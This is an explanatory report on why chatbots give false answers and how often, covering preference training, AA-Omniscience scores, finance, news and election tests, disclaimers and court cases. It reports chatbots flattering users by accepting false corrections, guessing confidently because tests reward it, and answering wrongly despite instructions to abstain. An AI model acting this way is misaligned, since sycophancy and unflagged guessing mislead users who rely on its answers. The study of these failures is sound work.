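OpenAI's claim doesn't contradict the result about pretraining either, since later training can move probability from guesses to abstentions. The table-lookup program avoids all false statements but answers too few questions to be of much use. To avoid them while answering a wide range of questions, a chatbot needs a good estimate of when it is likely to be wrong. The negative scores on SimpleQA suggest that leading models in early 2026 lacked such an estimate or did not use it.

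### Training on what people prefer

Another proposed cause is the stage of training in which people compare a model's answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people will like, and then adjust the chatbot to get high scores from it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. The chatbot then learns to sound sure whether or not it is right.

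People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that all five chatbots it tested systematically told users what they wanted to hear. Such a chatbot may accept a user's false correction, an error that one-off facts and test scores don't explain very well.

Human preferences can't be the original cause of false statements, however, because models produce them straight after pretraining, before anyone has rated an answer. The evidence on what the ratings do is also mixed. Kalai and colleagues noted in 2025 that training on human feedback has reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The mathematics experiment that rewarded "I don't know" changed how often models gave wrong answers through scoring alone, using known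 solutions rather than human ratings to check the answers.

Müller and colleagues treat the statistical, computational and preference accounts as complementary. The statistical and preference accounts have much in common, because a rater who prefers a confident answer to "I don't know" rewards guessing in the same way as a test that gives zero for both wrong answers and abstentions. Their remedies differ. If tests are the main problem, developers need new scoring rules, but if raters are, developers need to give them better instructions or the means to check facts. For plain factual questions, the evidence for the scoring account is stronger. The diagonal proof sets a limit for all models but explains little about everyday errors.

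### AA-Omniscience

The testing company Artificial Analysis has built a test that penalizes errors in the way Kalai and colleagues recommend. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. For one question, a model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models have no tools. The prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong, but it does not state a numerical penalty.

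The test reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct one.

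Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, of the 36 models in the November 2025 launch paper. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus (39% against 36%). But its hallucination rate was 81%, which means it got about 49% of the questions wrong, for a net score of about −10.

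Scores on this first version rose quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, mainly through higher accuracy. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 40, again mostly through higher accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). More accurate models did not always hallucinate less. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, its accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate had risen from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the two changes canceled out in the net score.

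Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published, corrected others and added new ones, so scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Most models score lower on the new version, which is harder. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Although the difference between 4.8 and 67 does not measure progress, the best models have clearly improved a great deal in a year.

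Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model on the test, answered 79% of the questions correctly without tools. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67%, so it answered 12% of the questions incorrectly. That is about 57% of the 21% it did not get right, though the published figures are rounded and the true share could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. When the model did not give the right answer, it therefore gave a wrong one more often than not.

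The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. Fable 5.2 now abstains or is only partly right on 9% of questions. If it learned those answers, it would get 88% of all questions right and still only 12% wrong, which is better. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%, because the rate covers only the questions a model does not answer correctly, and it would answer all of those wrong.

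Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, 4% at its medium reasoning setting. It therefore gets at most 4% of all the questions wrong, about a third of Fable 5.2's share. However, it is not among the top three for net score, where third place is 64, so it gets no more than about two thirds of the questions right. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. A small model can achieve a low rate by abstaining on almost every question. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a model with no ability in Māori can easily recognize that it cannot answer a question in the language, whereas a model with a little ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

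TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a much higher hallucination rate, 91%, on the first version of the test. The models and the questions have both changed since then, but such a large difference suggests that developers have considerable control over how readily a model guesses. They now also have a reason to reduce guessing, because Artificial Analysis includes the hallucination rate in its overall ranking of models, with half the weight it gives to accuracy on the same test.

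## How often everyday questions go wrong

AA-Omniscience tests chatbots with difficult questions that have short, easily marked answers. Most people ask chatbots more open-ended questions, such as how to vote by mail or whether to pay into a pension, and a useful reply takes several sentences. Testers have to decide how much of such a reply must be right for it to count as correct, and that decision can more than double the measured error rate.

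One question in a test of news answers was how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A chatbot that answers "three" is right, but a grader who checks sources will mark it down if it cites a page that doesn't mention the tournament, and a grader who expects the names of the countries will call the answer incomplete.

### Money

In September 2026, the British company Saturn reported in *Artificial Authority* that chatbots made mistakes on 57% of financial questions. Its staff put 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings to 18 models. They asked each question five times because a model's answers vary. The 57% is an average over 17 models, excluding one retired model.

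Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that people shouldn't rely on general-purpose chatbots for advice. It also chose the questions and the grading rule. The failure rates in the table come from Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026), a news report for investment professionals.

| Models | Answers that failed |
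|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), a paid model and the best overall | 39% |
| Average of paid models | 49% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (max), the best free model | 56% |
| Average of free models | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst free model | 82% |

Paid models had a failure rate 14 percentage points lower than free ones on average. But the best and worst free models were 26 points apart, so the choice of model can matter more than whether the user pays. The overall figure also depends on which models Saturn included, since testing only paid models would have given a failure rate of 49%. Randall does not report whether the models could search the web, which would matter for tax limits that change from year to year.

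Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Small chances of missing an item therefore add up, as small risks of error do in a long calculation. Suppose a complete answer needs five items and a chatbot gets each one right 84.5% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right only 43% of the time, which matches the average pass rate in Saturn's test. With twelve items and the same accuracy on each, the pass rate drops to 13%.

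Bad arithmetic may explain part of the poor performance on Saturn's hard questions, which involved several parts, interacting tax rules and precise figures. The models passed only 12% of those on average, and even Claude Opus 5 failed 67%. But bad arithmetic can't explain why the models also failed 46% of the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation.

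Most of the failures were omissions. In 37.1% of failures, the answer was incomplete in a way that Saturn's other categories did not cover, and in another 18.4% it left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and out-of-date rules for 2.3%. Since 57% of answers failed, about 32% of all answers failed because of an omission and about 3.5% because of an invented rule.

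Saturn reported that chatbots get 57% of financial questions wrong, but its own breakdown doesn't show that more than half of the answers contained a false statement. Omissions can still be expensive. A chatbot may explain a tax relief correctly but leave out the deadline for claiming it, and a person who relies on that answer could lose the money.

### News

In February 2025, the BBC published a study of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. It found "significant issues" in 51% of the answers. Stokel-Walker (2026) calls these "significant errors" in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*, but only around a fifth of the answers contained factual mistakes, such as incorrect dates or numbers. The chatbots altered or invented about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles.

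The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The broadcasters put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of the same four chatbots in May and June 2025. Journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing, which means adding a point of view the source did not express.

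Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, which the EBU and BBC define in a toolkit based on the research as one that "could materially mislead the user". Sourcing was the most common problem, in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations, at 20% and context at 14%. These figures add up to more than 45% because an answer could have more than one kind of issue.

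Sourcing problems also explain most of the difference between the chatbots. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of Copilot (37%), ChatGPT (36%) or Perplexity (30%). It had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, for instance, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact and linked to an unrelated newspaper video.

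The broadcasters began each question by asking the chatbot to use their material where possible. Most users wouldn't do this, and it may have made sourcing problems more common than in ordinary use. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since chatbots can draw readers away from their websites.

Some questions were much harder than others. Not counting sourcing problems, 9% of answers about the number of World Cup host countries had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll. The toll kept changing, so an answer could be out of date even if it came from a genuine news report.

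In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

A test from February 2026 produced much better results. Over 14 days, researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions, each based on a BBC story published the same day, and put them to six chatbots that could search the web (Stanford HAI, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, 2026). Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. Across all six chatbots, about 12% of the answers were wrong.

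The multiple-choice format accounts for some of the improvement. When the chatbots had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. The researchers also marked only whether the answer was correct, so a chatbot lost no marks for a poor source or missing context.

More than 70% of the mistakes came from the search, when the chatbot either found no relevant page or found one on the same subject with different facts. In one case, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. This kind of mistake was especially common in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five regional services. When a chatbot found a correct source, it nearly always gave the right answer.

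All these questions were well formed, but people often misremember a name or combine two events. To imitate this, the researchers added one small false detail to each question in a set about the United States and Canada. The four leading models in this part of the test had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions. With the false details, Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details, so it must sometimes have identified the false detail and still chosen the wrong answer.

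### Voting

Voting rules are hard for chatbots because they differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) explains. A page that was correct two years ago may now give the wrong deadline.

Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that in a 2024 test, most of the testers judged about half of the chatbots' answers to election questions inaccurate. One inaccurate answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians can vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the United States.

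The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger test before the November 2026 midterm elections. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, its founder, Gardner (2026), reports on 151,872 answers that ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search gave about 63 close races. The researchers took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they were questions people really ask. The answers cited an average of about ten sources each, which suggests that the products were usually searching the web.

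In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained wrong or outdated information. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error.

A third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gardner names the products but not the models behind them, so these rates can't be attributed to a particular version of Claude or ChatGPT.

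OpenAI has tried to reduce such mistakes by giving ChatGPT a better source. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on October 20 that ChatGPT could now use voting information that the organization Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. A maintained source should help with the main weakness of web search here, which is that old pages stay online.

### What the tests count as an error

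In a test of election answers by the company Forum AI, the failure rate depended heavily on what counted as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok together failed 90% of the time on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only about 36% of the answers contained a factual error. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, by one of Forum AI's experts, explains that an answer could also fail for a clear partisan lean or for citing a foreign state-controlled outlet.

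The table compares the broadest failure rate in four of these tests with a narrower one from the same test.

| Test | Broad measure | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn, money, 2026 | 57% lacked or got wrong at least one required item | About 25% failed for a reason other than the two kinds of omission |
| EBU and BBC, news, 2025 | 81% had an issue of any size | 20% had a significant accuracy issue |
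| Forum AI, elections, 2026 | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 36% had a factual error |
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting logistics, October 2026 | 13.9% had a wrong or outdated fact | 5.9% could mislead a voter |

The narrower rates are still high for products that people use to look things up. But even these rates measure different things, so the table does not show that chatbots are better at voting rules than at news.

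How a study counts refusals also affects its results. The EBU and BBC left them out of their percentages, which hardly mattered because the chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. In the voting test, 32% of responses to Spanish questions were refusals, error messages or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal doesn't give the voter false information, so counting only false statements would make a chatbot that often refuses look safer. It would also hide that Spanish speakers got less help.

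The mix of questions affects the failure rate less than the grading rule does, at least in Saturn's test. If nine in ten real questions were like its easiest ones and the rest like its hard ones, the failure rate would be about 50% instead of 57%. Omissions alone account for much more of the failure rate than that difference.

### From wrong answers to harm

None of these tests followed people who acted on the answers, so none recorded actual losses. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports only that the mistakes in Saturn's test could cost users "tens of thousands of pounds". Pass-or-fail marking also counts an error that costs someone a year's pension savings the same as one that costs a few pounds.

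Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about voting and 59 get an answer that could mislead them. Some of those 59 will check it, and others will already know the right date or hear it from a neighbor. The error rate would be 5.9% whether nearly all of them lose their vote or almost none do.

States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers on common voter questions, most recently in January and February 2026. The answers directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time. A test that counts only wrong facts would miss this problem, which matters because a person with the right link can catch a wrong date before relying on it.

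The harm also depends on what people would have done without a chatbot. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert said that a teacher whose students did that well with a search engine "would be ecstatic". A failure rate of about one in four may therefore be an improvement for some users but worse for those who would otherwise have gone straight to a reliable source.

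Another approach is to ask what would happen if someone followed a chatbot's advice. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey describes research of this kind for the MIT Sloan School of Management. The advice encouraged people to save more, spread their investments and take less risk as they got older, all of which would help many households. Such advice could fail Saturn's test by leaving out one allowance or deadline and still leave the person better off. But it often failed to adjust properly when someone lost their job, and it varied with how the question was worded, including the gender and financial knowledge the wording suggested.

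## What the warnings say and why developers give them

Most chatbot disclaimers could apply to any answer on any subject. Microsoft was unusually specific about a function it tested in Excel, its spreadsheet program, and told people not to use the function for calculations.

### The COPILOT function in Excel

In Excel, the formula =SUM(A1:A10) adds up ten cells. In August 2025, Microsoft began testing a function that instead sends a written request to a language model. For example, =COPILOT("Classify this feedback", D4:D18) would label fifteen customer comments. In *You can now bring AI to your formulas with COPILOT function*, Catherine Pidgeon of the Excel team recommended it for summaries, lists, brainstorming and sorting text into categories.

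On its help page, Microsoft told users to avoid the COPILOT function for numerical calculations and to use ordinary formulas, such as SUM or AVERAGE, "for any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility". It also advised against using it for financial reports and legal documents. In April 2026 the function ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and could not search the web. According to a later version of Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, the company had added web search by June but kept the same model and the same warning about calculations.

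Spreadsheets need accuracy because an error in one cell can affect others. A wrong sales figure may carry through a subtotal and a tax estimate into a chart. In *Introducing Excel's New COPILOT Function*, an article for the accountancy body ICAEW, Bastick (2025) describes asking the function to project the sales of five products over five years from the first year's sales and annual growth rates. The table looked convincing, but one cell contained 22,517 instead of 22,497, and every figure for the final year was wrong.

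That error is less than 0.1%, and the last digit is right, so someone glancing at the number would probably miss it. The COPILOT cell showed only the request, not the starting figure and growth rate that an ordinary formula would show, so anyone checking the number had to recalculate it.

Reproducibility is a separate requirement from accuracy, since a function can return the same wrong answer every time. Excel recalculates a formula when its data changes, and people expect the same data to give the same result. Otherwise, two colleagues could open the same budget and see different totals. Microsoft warned that its COPILOT function might return different results on recalculation, and suggested that users paste results as fixed values to keep them. Even if any one result is unlikely to change, the chance that at least one will change grows with the number of cells using the function.

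Pidgeon gave =COPILOT("Sum these values", A1:A10) as an example of a task that does not suit a language model, and wrote that the team was looking into guidance for people who tried it.

The warning applied only to this preview function. Microsoft also uses the Copilot name for a consumer chatbot, various workplace products and a side pane in Excel, so the warning does not show that Microsoft considers all of them unfit for calculations. How an assistant does a calculation also matters. If it writes =SUM(A1:A10) into a cell, Excel does the adding, and the main risk is that the formula refers to the wrong cells.

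Microsoft announced on August 13, 2026 that it would withdraw the COPILOT function on September 14. Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) gives only one reason, that the change would streamline Copilot within Excel. The current version of Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* confirms the date and gives no technical reason either. Old results stay in a workbook as stored values, but a cell that recalculates now shows a #NAME? error.

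Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* offers cost, security and fear of lawsuits over wrong figures as guesses at why Microsoft withdrew the function. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that Microsoft found the function's arithmetic too poor to repair.

### Notices and terms for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The notices in the chat window are short. In June 2025, ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", as quoted in Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong*. Gemini's footnote is "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", according to BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*. Claude has a similar line.

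The companies give more detail on their help pages, which are OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* and Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*. The table combines these pages with OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
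| How answers can mislead | Can sound confident when wrong | Can include quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact | Can present inaccurate information as fact |
| What users should do | Verify important information with reliable sources | Use other sources too, and scrutinize high-stakes advice | Double-check what it says about people |
| Uses the company rules out | Replacing professional advice; decisions about a person's job, credit or housing, among others | Buying or selling securities | Relying on it for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice |

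Microsoft warned people against using its Excel function for arithmetic, but none of the three companies gives a similar warning on its help page. OpenAI lists ChatGPT's code tool as a way to get accurate calculations, which fits the finding that giving GPT-5.5 a calculator eliminated its multiplication errors.

The terms of use are stricter than the notices. In its terms, Anthropic tells users not to rely on any outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy". Someone who followed this literally would have to check every sum and date, and checking a simple subtraction takes about as long as doing it. On its help page, Anthropic asks for careful scrutiny only of high-stakes advice. Similarly, OpenAI asks users in the chat window to check "important info", but its terms require them to evaluate all output before using or sharing it. The looser advice is much more realistic, though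 it leaves users to decide which answers are important.

Anthropic also warns that an answer may seem accurate just because it is detailed or specific. This is more useful than a general warning about mistakes, because users learn that an exact figure such as 22,517 was not necessarily calculated properly.

Users can't tell from a fixed notice which answers to check. Office Watch points out that every call to the COPILOT function came with the words "AI-generated content may be incorrect", whether the result was right or wrong. A warning about a particular task is more informative because a user who reads it can choose another tool before asking. An answer that marks a specific date or number as uncertain can be more useful still, because it can show the user what to check.

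Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. If the same notice appears under every answer, the user faces a 10% risk of error each time. If the model instead hedges on 20 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones, then 40% of the hedged answers are wrong but only 2.5% of the others. The user can catch 8 of the 10 errors by checking those 20 answers. If the model hedged at random, about 10% of the answers in each group would be wrong, and the hedges would be no more useful than the notice.

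### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave, and both sets of rules address uncertainty. Under OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, a model should express uncertainty when that would, or should, change what the user does. A doubtful tax deadline would need a hedge more than doubtful trivia. In the document's 2025 versions, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

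Under this ranking, hedging is worthwhile only some of the time. OpenAI gives no scores, but suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −1 points, and the model has a probability *p* of being right. A confident answer then earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, and a hedged one earns 1.3*p* − 0.5. The confident answer is better when *p* is above about 71%, and abstaining is better when *p* is below about 38%. Between these cutoffs, the model should answer and hedge. Different scores would move them.

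In the document it calls Claude's constitution, a new version of which it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, to acknowledge when it doesn't know something, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also treats needless caveats as a fault, and OpenAI likewise tells its models to avoid excessive hedging and disclaimers. Both companies therefore want their models to express doubt where it is justified rather than add a warning to every reply.

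These statements describe what the companies want, but the models don't reliably do it. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers on AA-Omniscience despite being instructed to answer only if confident.

General disclaimers within answers have become rare in at least one area, medical advice. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* summarizes a 2025 study of models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers, released between 2022 and 2025. The researchers gave them 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, and looked for a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical guidance. Such a statement appeared in 26% of the outputs from 2022 but only 1% of those from 2025. Google's models included more disclaimers than the others, while GPT-4.5 and Grok included none when analyzing the images.

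The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so some of the other 99% of answers may still have advised caution. They counted only what the models wrote, not the fixed notice in a chat window. A stock sentence such as "I am not a doctor" resembles that notice because it can accompany good and bad answers alike. Losing it would matter less if models had become better at pointing out the particular claims they were unsure of, but the researchers' count did not measure that.

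The drop is consistent with the companies' dislike of needless caveats, but that doesn't prove their rules caused it. Developers may also have trained models on the preferences of people who found the disclaimers tiresome.

### Reasons for warning

The simplest reason for the warnings is that the companies know their products make mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2025 that ChatGPT still hallucinates, although GPT-5 did so less than earlier models. A month earlier, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that the advice to double-check would remain "until we are provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains", as quoted by LatestLY.

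That is a demanding standard. A chatbot could be better than any accountant at arithmetic and still fail to meet it because of mistakes about medicine or local voting rules. Users therefore can't tell much from the notice about how often a given model is wrong on a given subject, and a company could leave the notice unchanged even if the model improved a great deal.

Companies also give warnings to prevent harm. This is clearest when they single out medical, legal and financial advice, since a mistake there can damage someone's health or lose them their savings. Some usage rules also protect people who aren't using the chatbot. OpenAI, for example, forbids users to make hiring, lending or housing decisions about a person based on ChatGPT's output. This protects applicants who may not know that anyone consulted the chatbot.

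Microsoft's advice for product designers, *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, presents Gemini's notice as a way to reduce overreliance. Microsoft adds that such measures can backfire and that designers should test them with real users. The next section covers experiments on whether the notices work.

The third reason is legal protection. Both OpenAI and Anthropic provide their consumer services "as is", without any guarantee of accuracy, and limit what they will pay if something goes wrong. OpenAI's limit is $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's is $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. A person who lost thousands of dollars through a wrong answer could recover very little under these terms, though both companies acknowledge that some places don't allow all of the limits. Anthropic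 states that it would not offer the service without these limits.

One warning can serve several of these purposes. OpenAI tells users twice in its terms not to treat output as a sole source of truth, first as advice about accuracy and then, in capital letters, in its disclaimer of warranties. The advice is sound, and it also helps OpenAI if someone sues.

### Two court cases

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI for defamation over an answer that ChatGPT gave in 2023. Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link to the complaint. It then produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group, although the real complaint did not mention him.

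In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because of the company's warnings. OpenAI had told users in its terms and in the product that ChatGPT could give inaccurate information, and Riehl knew this. ChatGPT had also indicated in the same conversation that it could not read the document. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact.

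The court also rejected the claim on two other grounds, either of which would have been enough. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault to the degree the law required, and he had suffered no damage that the court could compensate. The decision therefore does not establish that a notice alone protects a company. The case would be much harder if a reader had believed a false accusation and repeated it to an employer, and other courts do not have to follow a trial court in Georgia.

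Air Canada lost a smaller case in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, had asked the chatbot on the airline's website in November 2022 about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt did so, but the airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

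Air Canada argued that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy and, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected both arguments. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

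The airline did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model. The tribunal also did not have to decide whether a prominent warning would have changed the outcome. But its reasoning would make such a warning less persuasive when a business answers questions about its own prices and rules. Customers have good reason to expect a company to know its own policy, whereas Riehl had been told that ChatGPT could not read the document it was describing.

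In September 2025 a German court also ruled against a chatbot's developer. The Hamburg Regional Court provisionally barred Elon Musk's company xAI from repeating a false statement by its chatbot, Grok, that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. Such an order stops a statement from spreading but does not award damages, so the court was deciding a different question from the one in Georgia. Together, the three decisions suggest that the effect of a notice depends on the country, what the claimant wants from the court, and whether the person reading the answer had good reason to doubt it.

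### Promoting a product for the uses it carries warnings about

Critics object that companies sell chatbots as helpers for serious work while warning people not to depend on them for it. Microsoft, for example, promised that the Excel function would "supercharge your workflows" but advised people not to use it where accuracy mattered. ITPro's *Microsoft touts new Copilot features in Excel* contrasted the promise with the advice, and Bastick remarked that just about any calculation in Excel needs to be accurate.

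This criticism is only partly fair to Microsoft. Its launch examples were mostly about text, and sorting customer comments into categories is a useful job that no ordinary formula does well. The company also said from the start that the function was unsuitable for adding up a column. However, people expect a spreadsheet's cells to calculate correctly, and the function put predicted text in the same grid as calculated numbers.

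The consumer version of Copilot gave critics a better example. Microsoft's October 2025 terms described it as "for entertainment purposes only" and told people not to rely on it for important advice (Microsoft, 2025). These terms do not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, unless a particular app or service states that they do. Windows Central reported that, after the line attracted attention online, a Microsoft spokesperson called it "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion in Bing. Microsoft also confirmed that the wording needed updating, according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*.

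The explanation is plausible, but Microsoft had rewritten and reorganized those terms in October 2025 and left the line in. A company that wants people to use its product at work can hardly expect them to take such a warning literally, and users who learn to ignore an exaggerated warning may also ignore a sensible one.

OpenAI responds to this kind of criticism by saying that a chatbot can help with a serious question without being the final authority on it. Turley told The Verge that people would continue to use ChatGPT more as a second opinion than as their main source of facts, and OpenAI recommends treating ChatGPT's output as a first draft. In January 2026, the company similarly described ChatGPT Health, a new part of the product for questions about medical records and test results, as supporting medical care, not replacing it.

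Using a chatbot for a second opinion makes sense for a patient who has already seen a doctor, because they can compare the two opinions and ask about any difference. A person who turns to ChatGPT because they can't afford an appointment has nothing to compare its answer with, and may be unable to follow the advice to check it.

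## Why people accept wrong answers, and whether warnings help

A wrong answer causes trouble only if someone relies on it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. One does not always lead to the next. A person may suspect that a tax deadline is wrong but use it anyway because looking it up is a nuisance, while someone else may reject a correct deadline without checking it. A warning prevents a mistake only if it makes the person doubt the wrong answer, the person then checks it, and the check finds the error.

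### How often wrong answers sound unsure

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) how often five open models hedge without being asked to. They tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super in May 2026, with no mention of search or other tools. Each of the 142 factual questions had a complete version and a version with its subject left out. For example, "Geronimo" became "this chief" in a question about which tribe he led.

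| | Complete questions | Subject left out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the models did not answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |
| Correct answers with a hedge | 8.2% | 16.4% |

When a question's subject was missing, the models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. The guesses were wrong more often than answers to the complete questions, but wrong guesses were not significantly more likely to contain a hedge. Across both versions of the questions, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, as one would expect if developers' tests reward guessing.

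The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of the time) than when they were right (11.1%). The researchers used AUROC to measure how much this helps a reader. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded more doubtfully than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. The models' wording scored 0.56, where 1 is a perfect signal and 0.5 is a useless one.

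The score is so low because hedges usually don't distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. In about 22% of such pairs, only the wrong answer has a hedge, and in about 8%, only the correct one does. In the other 70%, both answers have a hedge or neither does, so the reader can only guess. Adding half of that 70% to the 22% gives a score of about 0.57. The published figure is slightly different because it also counts emphatic words such as "definitely".

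A hedge was still a good reason for caution, since 64.0% of the hedged answers were wrong. But 40.2% of the unhedged answers were also wrong, so those needed checking too.

These rates do not describe the leading chatbots of late 2026. The researchers tested no proprietary models, and they turned reasoning off or used its lowest setting. They also told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. Some of the questions came from a test written to induce errors, and 14 referred to answer options that the models were not given.

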